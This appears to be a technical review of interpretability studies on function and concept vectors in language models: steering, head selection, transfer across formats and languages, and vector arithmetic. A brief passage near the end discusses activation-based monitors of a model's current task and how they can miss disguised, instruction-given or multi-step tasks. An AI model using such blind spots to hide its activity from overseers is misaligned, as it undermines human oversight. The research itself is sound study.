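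| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 1 | 3.7 | 7 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |

Sentiment flipping is poor evidence about the limits of vectors. Even with five demonstrations, the models never scored above 5%, so they showed hardly any ability that a vector could have preserved. The scoring method may partly explain the low scores, since a phrase with the opposite sentiment can take many forms. Nadaf acknowledges that checking the first token is uninformative for this task.

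Word reversal is a more convincing failure in two of the models, where the vector did not reproduce most of the demonstrations' effect. The instruction-tuned Llama model reversed 47% of words after five demonstrations but only 18.5% with the vector, and the base Gemma model fell from 28% to 8.5%. By contrast, the instruction-tuned Gemma model could already reverse a third of the words from the wording alone.

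In the pilot, Nadaf suggested that capitalization failed because models process tokens instead of letters, and a single direction might not be able to express an operation on letters. Before the larger study, Nadaf therefore predicted 0 to 5% accuracy for upper case and 5 to 20% for first letters. The actual averages over the six models were 47.3% and 63.2%.

On capitalization, the base Llama model scored 0% in the pilot and 41.3% in the larger study, which used new templates. Scores on single templates ranged from 0 to 90% for this task, so failure on one set of wordings is weak evidence that no vector can perform it. Scores also varied by model family. The average was 47.3%, but the instruction-tuned Gemma model reached 86.5% and the base Mistral model 3%. Mistral reached only 8% with five demonstrations, so the vector alone can't explain its failure.

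### Vectors that work where no answer is readable

The logit lens converts the model's state after an intermediate layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, as if that state were the final one. If the right answer is near the top, the model has already computed it by that layer in a form that its output stage can decode.

In only three of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector failed where the lens could find the answer, a pattern Nadaf had expected. In ten others, the vector worked, but the lens found the answer among its top ten tokens in less than 10% of cases at every layer. The most striking example is naming capitals in the base Llama model. With the best template, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

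But the lens readings come from prompts without the vector. On these, the model names only 8% of capitals, so it isn't surprising that the lens finds few of them. Nadaf repeated the readings with the vector added, and the lens still found at most 7.8% of capitals in the later layers. This result is stronger but puzzling, because the reading after the last layer should match the model's own prediction, and the model was giving the right capital in most cases.

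The first-letter task points to a problem with the measurement. The base Llama model names the right first letter 17% of the time without help, yet that letter never appears in the lens's top ten, even after the last layer. The two tests must count answers differently. In the first, the model can write up to three tokens, while the second checks for a particular token at a single position. For this task, Nadaf checked for the bare letter, which is a different token from the letter with a space before it. Three of the ten cases concern first letters, so the count of ten may be too high.

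Small neural networks trained to decode the answer from the model's states succeeded in five of the ten cases. In those five, the states contained the information in a form that the lens couldn't decode.

Nadaf also converted the vectors themselves into token rankings. Even for vectors with over 90% accuracy, the top tokens were mostly unrelated fragments, such as "deo" and "aday". On average, less than 4% of the top 50 tokens matched a correct answer for the task. This fits Todd and colleagues' conclusion that a vector triggers a computation in later layers.

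### What the prompt already tells the model

Every template names its task, so the target prompt already contains the instruction that the vector is supposed to supply. This weakens the evidence for Nadaf's conclusion that the vectors carry an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on the style of the prompt. The 20 templates used in 2023 were a stricter test because they changed only labels such as "Q" and "A".

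The base Llama model names 84% of capitals correctly after five demonstrations, so it has learned most of them. Yet it scores only 8% on prompts such as "The capital of France is", which leave little doubt about the task. It may be continuing with a description of the city instead of its name. If so, the vector could mainly be adding a signal to give a short answer at once, and such a signal would transfer easily between wordings.

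Across the 12 tasks, accuracy with the vector correlates with accuracy on the query alone, at 0.73 to 0.87 depending on the model. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones. The correlation is a weaker guide to how much a vector contributes, because accuracy with the vector includes what the model could already do without it. For example, the capitals task has one of the lowest baselines on the base Llama model and the largest gain.

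A control with mismatched tasks could separate the two explanations. If the antonym vector also helped the model complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the gain would come from a general signal to answer. If only the capital vector helped, it would have to contain something specific to capitals, even though the prompt already names the task.

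## Moving a vector to multiple choice and to another language

*Steerable but Not Decodable* used only open English wordings. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (ICLR 2026), Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson took vectors from multiple-choice questions and from French prompts and added them to open English prompts.

The experiments use seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, the past tense, plurals, a thing and its category ("apple" and "fruit"), and a cause and its effect ("rain" and "wet"). Each relation appears in three prompt formats: open questions in English, open questions in French (or Spanish, in some tests), and multiple choice in English. For example, a multiple-choice demonstration for antonyms gives the word "unveil", lists "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal" as options (a) to (d), and then gives the response "(d)". None of the prompts names its relation,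 so the model has to infer it from the demonstrations. There are five demonstrations in an open prompt and three in a multiple-choice one.

Each of the 21 combinations had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

### Choosing heads by effect and by similarity

For function vectors, the Amsterdam group ranked the attention heads by indirect effect, much as Todd and colleagues had. They corrupted the prompts by replacing the questions instead of shuffling the answers, as in "house: cold, eagle: small, clean:". They also averaged the effect over all three formats, whereas Todd and colleagues had used only open prompts.

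A concept vector is also a sum of head outputs, but it uses the heads that represent the same relation similarly in every prompt format. The group found these heads with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they recorded the output at the last token of every prompt and computed the cosine similarity of each pair of outputs. They then checked whether prompts with the same relation gave more similar outputs than prompts with different relations.

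This small example uses invented numbers for four prompts and two heads. Each cell gives the similarity for head A, then for head B.

| | Antonym, open | Antonym, multiple choice | Category, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, multiple choice | 0.70 / 0.10 | | |
| Category, open | 0.30 / 0.90 | 0.20 / 0.05 | |
| Category, multiple choice | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.08 |

The two antonym prompts share a relation, as do the two category prompts. A second matrix, the design matrix, has a 1 for these two pairs and a 0 for the other four. The head's score is Spearman's rank correlation between the similarities and the design matrix's entries, so it depends only on the order of the similarities.

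For head A, the two pairs with a shared relation are the most similar of the six, and the score is 0.83, the highest possible with two ones and four zeros. For head B, those pairs rank third and fourth, and the score is 0. If the ones mark pairs with a shared format instead, head A scores 0 and head B scores 0.83. So head A tracks the relation and head B tracks the format. The real calculation uses 1,050 prompts, which give about 550,000 pairs for each head.

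A head can have a high score without influencing the answer, or a large indirect effect even though its output varies with the format. Still, if models solve these tasks by first working out the relation in an abstract form, one might expect the same heads to rank highest on both measures.

### Function vectors group by format

The two rankings have few top heads in common, although both kinds of head occur in similar layers. The top 20 heads in each ranking overlap by one head in Llama 8B, none in Llama 70B, four in Qwen 7B and one in Qwen 72B. The rankings aren't completely independent, however. In Llama 70B, the top 100 overlap by six heads, whereas two random sets of 100 from the model's 5,120 heads would overlap by about two.

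In Llama 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Function vectors from the same format had an average similarity of 0.90. The antonym vector from multiple choice is therefore much more similar to the category vector from multiple choice than to the antonym vector from open questions. Concept vectors grouped by relation across formats but were still partly affected by format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within the same format.

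Changing the language affects the vectors less than switching to multiple choice. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of the two Llama models, found that function vectors still grouped by relation across languages as long as the questions were open-ended. Concept vectors for the same relation had a similarity of about 0.8 across languages and about 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

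The function vectors still grouped by format when the researchers removed the letters from the multiple-choice prompts and had the model write out the chosen option. So the difference doesn't seem to come only from having to answer with "d" instead of a word. But the model still had to pick its answer from a list instead of recalling it. This may matter, because the 2025 study had found that function-vector heads are especially sensitive to whether the answer is already in the prompt.

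The group concludes that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", not simply "antonym". If some heads in the vector compared the options while others carried the relation, a shared representation of the relation would most naturally be in the three heads that rank among the top ten for every format in Llama 70B. The outputs of these heads did group by relation among the multiple-choice prompts, but for the same relation, the outputs from open and multiple-choice prompts were again nearly orthogonal.

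Near-orthogonality is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a large format component can hide a small shared one. Suppose that every function vector is the sum of a relation part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, and that different parts are all at right angles to one another. Two vectors that share only their format then have a similarity of 0.9, while two that share only their relation have a similarity of 0.1, even though their relation parts are identical. The reported similarities don't rule out such a mixture.

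Some evidence suggests that the model's state as a whole is a mixture of this kind. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) describes a learned set of 73 directions in the residual stream in which states group by relation and not by format. On a measure of how cleanly the groups separate, relations scored 0.411 in these directions and formats scored −0.007. However, the formats were symbolic, question-and-answer and natural-language prompts, which differ less from one another than open questions do from multiple choice.

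### Steering a prompt that mixes two tasks

To compare the vectors' effects, the group wrote prompts that support two answers, such as "rich: poor, pretty: ugly, funny: boring, fast: rapide, strong: fort, start:". Three demonstrations give antonyms and two give French translations, so both "end" and "début" would be reasonable. Unaltered models tend to give the translation, whose demonstrations always come second. The group added a vector for the first relation to the last token's state and measured how much the probability of that relation's answer rose, using 100 prompts per relation.

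For the query "salty", Llama 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens rose most in probability, in percentage points, after the group added an antonym vector.

| Vector | Source of the vector | Largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | Open, English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 |
| Function vector | Open, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 |
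| Function vector | Multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 |
| Concept vector | Open, English | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Concept vector | Open, French | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Concept vector | Multiple choice | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore conveyed both the antonym relation and the language. This counts as a failure here because the test requires an English word, but the vector would be the better one for producing French antonyms.

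The function vector from multiple-choice prompts fails more clearly. It promotes the opening bracket of an answer such as "(d)" and no antonyms. The bracket is a little odd, because the group's example of a multiple-choice prompt already ends with an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter.

The same pattern appears less clearly across the seven relations. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when they came from open English prompts, the format of the test, but often lost much of it when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects, but these more often stayed positive whatever the source. The push towards French was substantial only in the two large models.

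The group also measured consistency by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token distributions after adding vectors from different formats. The distributions were closer together for concept vectors. But this measure favours weak vectors, because a vector with no effect would leave the same distribution whichever format it came from and so score as perfectly consistent. The gains in the table are better evidence, since they show concept vectors from all three sources producing the right word.

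A Spanish version of the test used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English, so that the right answer to "vivo" ("alive") was "muerto" ("dead"). Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym rather than an English one. They apparently strengthened the antonym task while the prompt determined the language. Both kinds of vector had weaker effects than in the English test.

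### Weak effects, and none without demonstrations

Concept vectors are steadier, but the tradeoff is that they do little on a zero-shot prompt. Opiełka and colleagues reported in 2025 that function vectors reached 50% in Llama 8B and 58% in Llama 70B on such prompts, while concept vectors reached 14% and 2%. The 2026 tests also found hardly any zero-shot effect from concept vectors. In the mixed prompts, three demonstrations already point to the relation, so the concept vector only has to make the model favor it. It can't replace the demonstrations.

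The two studies disagree about multiple choice. In the 2025 study, both kinds of vector steered the model little better than the baseline when they came from multiple-choice prompts. In the later study, a concept vector from multiple-choice prompts did much better, adding 35 points for "salty". The 2025 study also found that concept vectors from French prompts worked as well as those from English ones.

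In 2025, the function vectors followed the 2023 recipe, with 20 or 100 heads and a steering strength of 1, while the concept vectors used three heads and a strength of 10. In 2026, the group instead searched for the best number of heads and strength for each model, using antonym prompts and averaging over formats. They settled on one to five heads and a strength of 10 or 15 for both kinds of vector. In Llama 8B, each vector is the output of a single head multiplied by ten.

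The function vectors in the later test are therefore quite different from the original ones, and these choices may explain part of the contrast between function vectors and concept vectors. Both studies found that concept vectors carry over between French and English more reliably than function vectors do. The evidence that concept vectors also carry over from multiple choice comes only from the 2026 settings.

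### Changing the language but not the form of the answer

A function vector can move between languages with little loss if the answers keep the same form. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), using sentences in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The model had to name the emotions each sentence expresses, choosing from joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added emotions, and averaged it over the emotions.

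The table gives the scores for Qwen3 8B, in per cent, on prompts that state the task but contain no demonstrations.

| Language of the sentences | No vector | Vector from the same language | Range over all five source languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 50.5–54.4 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 41.3–44.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.3–44.2 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 60.3–62.8 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 70.7–74.5 |

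The vectors add 14 to 27 points, and the source language changes the result by less than 4 points. The English vector does better than the German one on German sentences.

Like Nadaf's templates, these prompts already name the task. Xue and colleagues therefore tried prompts that listed colours and nations among the possible labels. The score for English sentences was 0.6% without a vector and as high as 50.2% with one. A vector that merely favoured emotion words over colours could account for some of the rise, but the model still had to choose the right emotions for each sentence.

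This result probably differs from the "salty" example because the tasks require different kinds of output. A French antonym prompt requires a French answer, and its function vector encodes that requirement. The emotion task has the same six categories in every language, so a vector that also encodes the form of the answer can still work in another language.

In translation experiments by Laiyk and colleagues, the vectors promoted correct answers in many languages. Removing the direction of one translation vector from the model's state also made translation worse in other languages, while accuracy on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most one or two points. This indicates that models use a signal shared across languages when they translate normally.

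### Whether models use the abstract representation

*Causality ≠ Invariance* presents its conclusion as a question on its poster: "LLMs Develop Abstract Representations of Concepts But Don't Rely on Them?" The argument for "yes" is that concept heads encode the relation in every format but have hardly any indirect effect.

The search for causal heads might favour format-specific ones, because it takes each head's output from one format and puts it into a prompt of the same format. The group therefore repeated the search in Llama 70B with outputs from one format and spoiled prompts from another. If concept heads drive the answer through a representation that all formats share, they should show up in this test.

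| Output taken from | Put into | Largest effect of one head | Shared with the top five function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, French | Open, English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open, English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Open, English | Open, French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open, French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open, English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open, French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

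The top five heads never included any of the top five concept heads, which supports the group's interpretation, at least for open questions. For multiple-choice prompts, the test provides little evidence, because no single head raised the probability of the right answer by more than two percentage points.

In the second row, a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to an open English question by 23 percentage points. This result is also easier to explain if function vectors from the two formats share a component for the relation, hidden under a larger component for the format, than if they have nothing in common.

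More generally, testing heads one at a time can understate their importance. If several concept heads carry the same information, repairing only one in a spoiled prompt may achieve little, even though the model relies on them together. The researchers suggest two explanations. Concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which turn it into an answer. Or they may form a parallel backup route that contributes little while the main route works.

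In a September 2026 follow-up, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues gave 17 models sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which the model should continue with "risk". They ranked the heads by concept score and by causal effect, set the outputs of more and more heads to zero at once, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads.

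Averaged over the 17 models, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing random heads did, with the largest gap when 12.5% of all heads were removed. For concept heads, the largest gap was 20.7 points, when 19.5% of all heads were removed. Over the first 30% of heads removed, removing either type lowered accuracy more than random removal in every model.

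So the claim that models don't rely on these heads is too strong, at least for this task, though it's unclear by how much. In Llama 70B, 19.5% of the heads is about 1,000, and at that size the two lists probably share many heads. The random heads also came from different layers than the ranked ones, which could affect the comparison. Removing only the concept heads that rank low for causal effect would give a clearer answer.

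A model can represent the relation correctly and still answer wrongly. In the 2025 study, the concept vector often represented the right relation on prompts the model got wrong. In one experiment by Pinier and colleagues, removing 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later concept heads in every trial.

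A model does not always need to represent a relation similarly across tasks to answer correctly. Opiełka and colleagues also tested "previous" and "next", using familiar lists such as the days of the week and rows of symbols in which the answer is next to a marker. Llama 70B got 98% of the list items and 62% of the symbol items right. But no head scored above 0.16 for representing these relations similarly across tasks, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation.

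The group links this to the model's trouble with rearranged alphabets. On puzzles that require finding the next letter, its accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero as more letters changed places. The link is plausible, but cosine similarity would not detect a representation that isn't a fixed direction.

The strongest counterexample finds shared heads in a different way. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose outputs, converted into words, describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. In Llama 3.1 8B, on average 73% of these heads were the same for prompts with examples and prompts with instructions. They differ from the function-vector heads, but strengthening their outputs on zero-shot prompts recovered 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task.

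These heads have representations that stay consistent across two kinds of prompt, and they clearly affect the answer. The similarity analysis may have missed such heads because it scores each head on all seven relations together. A head that is consistent only for antonyms would rank low, even if the model depends on it heavily for them. Yang and colleagues did not test multiple choice, so it is unknown whether their heads keep these properties in that format.

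## Vectors from written instructions and from worked examples

Most of the heads that Yang and colleagues found active for both instructions and examples are not the heads that make up function vectors. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared the function vectors produced by instructions and by examples. If the examples "hot: cold, tall: short" and the instruction "Create an opposing term" produce the same vector, the vector represents the task rather than the way of asking for it.

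### Extracting a vector from an instruction

Davidson and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B a set of demonstrations and asked it to work out the task and write ten instructions for a smaller model. They did this 20 times for instructions of up to ten words and 20 times for longer ones. The short instructions for antonyms include "Create an opposing term" and "Reverse the semantic meaning". They kept the five instructions on which the smaller model was most accurate, then averaged each attention head's output at the last token over 100 prompts that the smaller model answered correctly, 20 for each instruction.

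The standard method scores attention heads on prompts with shuffled answers, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. So Davidson and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with one of three kinds of text, each similar to it in length and in probability under the model.

| Kind of replacement | Example for "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | "cabbage(path_info ===" |
| A fragment of Wikipedia | "In normal gas exchange" |
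| An instruction for another task | "Change to past state" |

The first two remove any sign that the prompt sets a task, so a head could score well just by signalling that a task is present. The third keeps that sign and removes only the correct task, so it is the closest match to shuffled answers. The top heads differed little between the three, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over all three and over both instruction lengths. They then built the vector from the 20 highest-scoring heads in the usual way.

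Davidson and colleagues tested 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, focusing mainly on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 50 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, leaving out six classification tasks, such as labelling sentiment, because the instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer.

### Accuracy with one vector and with both

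These are the models' accuracies without any vector, in per cent, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Query alone | Shuffled demonstrations | Ten demonstrations | Instruction (average of the best five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 15.3 | 15.4 | 75.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 10.7 | 18.6 | 79.0 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 12.8 | 19.9 | 82.1 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 7.7 | 17.9 | 84.6 | 85.1 |

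On zero-shot prompts, the instruction vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. This is at least about half the improvement from the written instruction.

Vectors from demonstrations reached higher accuracies, but in a different test. Davidson and colleagues' main comparison adds them to prompts with shuffled demonstrations, which still show the model what an answer looks like. The demonstration vectors did worse on zero-shot prompts. The instruction vectors lost even more accuracy when moved from zero-shot prompts to shuffled demonstrations. Each kind of vector therefore works best in the setting its heads were selected for, or in the one most like it.

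Adding both vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four main models. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that the two contain complementary information. But adding two vectors also changes the residual stream more, so they tried adding the same vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both. Doubling was less successful when they put vectors into the setting they didn't come from, or chose the best layer for each model. So some of the benefit of combining the vectors probably comes from the larger change, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

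*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) avoids this problem by averaging task vectors instead of adding them, since an average of two vectors can't be longer than the longer one. When the average included an instruction vector, Idefics2, a model that also processes images, needed fewer examples to perform well. The paper suggests that the instruction defines the task in general terms, while the examples make the output format clear. These task vectors are copied states, not sums of head outputs, so the result supports the idea that instructions and examples provide complementary information but doesn't settle it for function vectors.

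Of the four models, only the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gained little from the instruction vector. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the layer. They added every vector at the usual depth, layer 11 of 32 in this model, but its instruction vector worked best at layer 15. The layer can't be the whole explanation, because a vector from the instruction-tuned version substantially improved the base model's performance when added at layer 11. The base model could evidently use an instruction vector there but didn't produce a good one itself.

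How well instruction vectors work seems to depend on the model's training. Davidson and colleagues compared four versions of the open model OLMo 2 7B, each released after a different stage of training. Instruction vectors improved after fine-tuning on sample answers and again after training on preferences between answers, but the final stage of reinforcement learning had little effect. Vectors from demonstrations worked in all four versions.

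### How far the heads overlap

The 20 heads for instructions and the 20 for demonstrations have seven in common in each of the two 3B models and four in each of the two 8B models. Most of the heads differ, but the overlap is about ten times what chance would give. The 3B models have 672 heads and the 8B models have 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average.

A cutoff at 20 heads may also understate the overlap. In the four main models, the top heads for demonstrations have an average indirect effect two to five times as large as that of the top heads for instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that recognising a task from an instruction is spread over more heads. If so, many heads have similar scores, and small differences determine which ones make the top 20.

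To test whether the heads are interchangeable, Davidson and colleagues took the heads selected with one form of prompt and summed their average outputs on the other form. These mixed vectors were all less accurate than the ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism behind both forms. They also ran two controls. Vectors from the 20 heads with the smallest effects did no better than adding nothing, and vectors from the 20 with the most negative effects often made the model worse, so not just any 20 heads will work.

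The mixed vectors usually lost less accuracy when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations than when the sources were swapped. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the heads' indirect effects, shown here as the average gain per head in percentage points.

| Model | Demonstration prompts: demonstration heads | Demonstration prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: demonstration heads |
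|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, the instruction heads affect demonstration prompts more than the demonstration heads affect instruction prompts. Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions rely on heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, and that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability.

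This holds only in absolute terms. On demonstration prompts, the instruction heads achieve 16 to 25% of what the demonstration heads do. On instruction prompts, the demonstration heads achieve 28 to 50% of what the instruction heads do, so the asymmetry is reversed by this relative measure. Davidson and colleagues argue that the scale of the effects can't explain their result, because the median head in the whole model has a larger effect on instruction prompts. But the median head has almost no effect on either kind of prompt, so it is a poor guide to the scale of the top heads' effects. The evidence that the two sets of heads differ is much better than the evidence that one set is more basic.

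### Switching off one form of prompt

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested the separation by disabling heads. They multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers so that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B would fail with one form of prompt but still succeed with the other. One form had ten examples, and the other had a written instruction and one example. They trained the numbers on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was making nouns plural, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

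| Heads suppressed | Prompts with ten examples | Prompts with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 |
| Those needed for instructions | 92 | 0 |
| Those needed for examples | 0 | 21 |

In the second row, the model can no longer follow the instruction, yet it still forms plurals almost perfectly from examples. It must therefore still be able to form plurals, but it has lost the route from the instruction to the task. The separation is less clean in the third row, where suppressing the heads needed for examples also removed most of the model's accuracy with instructions, so the two routes share something important.

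Results varied between the six tasks. The past tense and translation into French survived in both directions, plurals and capitalization survived only with examples, and country capitals survived only with instructions. Antonyms, the task that most of these experiments start from, did poorly in both directions, which makes them one of the least separable tasks.

Nam and colleagues trained their numbers to separate the two forms, so their result shows that the forms can be separated but not that the model normally keeps them separate. They also found that a model can have several largely separate sets of heads that are each sufficient for the same task. Finding different heads for two kinds of prompt is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms unless removing one set stops only one kind of prompt from working, as it did here.

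### What would count against two mechanisms

Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions and demonstrations engage different, partly overlapping mechanisms. Their evidence is that, for most tasks at least, mixed vectors worked less well than ordinary ones, and one form of prompt could be disabled without disabling the other. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) comes to a similar view by another method, reporting that prompting techniques with similar accuracy change a model's internal representations in distinct ways.

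A shared representation could still exist outside the heads selected by indirect effect. Davidson and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, and the abstract in the conference proceedings limits their conclusion to function vectors.

Yang and colleagues found evidence for such a representation. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one head in layer 13 has an output that decodes to "opposite" and "reverse", both after "The antonym of push is" and after pairs such as "narrow: wide". The pairs contain neither word, so the model must have inferred the relation. They also averaged the outputs of such heads for each kind of prompt, scaled them up, and inserted them while the model processed a bare query such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not.

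Their results also suggest why two prompts for the same task can differ so much in accuracy. Prompts that led to right answers activated more of the shared heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. Strengthening these heads corrected some failures. If this explanation is right, an instruction and a set of examples can produce the same signal at different strengths.

The figure of 73% for shared heads depends on a lenient definition. A head counts if, in at least a tenth of the prompts, one of its ten top words is on a list of words describing the task. The transplanted outputs are better evidence because they change the answer. But they have little effect on some tasks, so instructions and examples could still rely on separate heads for their function vectors. For antonyms, an instruction and a list of pairs most likely share part of their signal but produce different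 function vectors.

### Combining prompts and reading the current task

Davidson and colleagues see their results as support for the common practice of giving a model both an instruction and examples. If the two engage different attention heads, each can supply something the other lacks. The support is indirect, since they combined vectors rather than prompts, and doubling one vector sometimes worked as well as combining two. They had also removed tasks with an unclear answer format, where examples would probably add most to an instruction.

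A monitor could try to detect which task a model is performing by comparing the model's activations with a library of function vectors. A library built from demonstrations could miss a task given as an instruction, and Davidson and colleagues expect similar problems with role prompts and with tasks that a user has deliberately disguised.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that effective function vectors come mostly from the key colons in a prompt, such as the one just before the answer. When a task consists of independent parts, the vector tends to cover only part of it. A monitor may therefore miss the task if it reads the wrong token, and even at the right token it may detect only the current step.

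The heads that Yang and colleagues describe look more promising for this purpose, and they can even show when the model infers the wrong task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model should name the car's maker, "Dodge", but it answers "America". The second pair fits "product and country" as well as "product and producer". In prompts with this pair, the heads for producers were weaker and the heads for countries stronger than in prompts with an unambiguous pair. But identifying a task from these heads works only if a few words can describe the task, and someone has to choose those words in advance.

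## Adding and subtracting vectors to build a compound task

Davidson and colleagues added two vectors for the same task. Adding vectors for different tasks could be more useful, because a small set of simple vectors might cover many compound tasks without demonstrations of them. Todd and colleagues tested this in 2023 with lists of words and concluded that such sums work "to some extent".

### Naming the capital of the last country

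Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can either copy a country or name its capital, and it can do this for the first country or the last. This makes four tasks:

| | First country | Last country |
|---|---|---|
| Copy it | Italy | France |
| Name its capital | Rome | Paris |

Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors for three of these tasks from prompts with demonstrations. They calculated the fourth:

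Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

To see why the formula subtracts a vector, suppose that each vector has a part for the position (first or last), a part for the operation (copy or capital) and a part that all the list tasks share, such as a signal to answer with one word. Adding two of the vectors then gives

Last-Copy + First-Capital = last + copy + first + capital + 2 × shared

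This sum contains both positions and both operations, and the shared part is twice as large as it should be. The vector for First-Copy is first + copy + shared, so subtracting it leaves last + capital + shared, which is what a vector for the compound task should contain.

The formula makes the four vectors the corners of a parallelogram. With invented numbers, let First-Copy be (1, 1), Last-Copy (4, 2) and First-Capital (2, 5). The formula then gives (5, 6) for Last-Capital. Moving from First-Copy to Last-Copy adds (3, 1), and so does moving from First-Capital to Last-Capital. Experiments have to test whether real function vectors form a parallelogram, because the extraction method doesn't guarantee that they have separate parts.

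The same arithmetic is well known for words. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used Llama 2 7B to compute sums such as "Athens − Greece + China", where the nearest word should be "Beijing". The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with the model's raw hidden states, and 80% of the time after they transformed the states with the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings.

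In that case the result is a word, whereas Todd and colleagues' formula produces a task that the model still has to carry out on whatever list it receives. With their vector for "next item", GPT-J continued "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". A fixed offset between words can't produce such cycles, and it can't produce antonyms for the same reason.

### Eight compound tasks in three models

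Todd and colleagues used this formula to calculate eight vectors, each intended for a task that applies an operation other than copying to the last item instead of the first. They added each vector to zero-shot prompts and compared it with a vector extracted from demonstrations of the compound task.

The cells below give percentage accuracy with ten demonstrations, with the extracted vector, and with the composed vector, in that order. The figures cover all queries, including those the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

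| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25 / 2 / 7 | 53 / 26 / 17 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| Capitalize the word | 91 / 64 / 76 | 94 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| Country's capital | 32 / 15 / 60 | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| English to French | 45 / 16 / 6 | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |
| Past tense | 89 / 18 / 29 | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
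| Plural | 90 / 28 / 29 | 89 / 43 / 53 | 98 / 69 / 69 |
| First letter, as a capital | 75 / 76 / 95 | 85 / 89 / 89 | 67 / 60 / 68 |
| Product's company | 35 / 30 / 41 | 47 / 44 / 60 | 49 / 34 / 34 |

In 20 of the 24 cases, the composed vector does at least as well as the extracted one, even though it uses no demonstrations of the compound task. Averaged over the eight tasks, the composed vector scores 43% in GPT-J, 45% in Llama 2 13B and 65% in Llama 2 70B, compared with 31%, 49% and 62% for the extracted vector. Demonstrations do better on average, at 60%, 78% and 80%.

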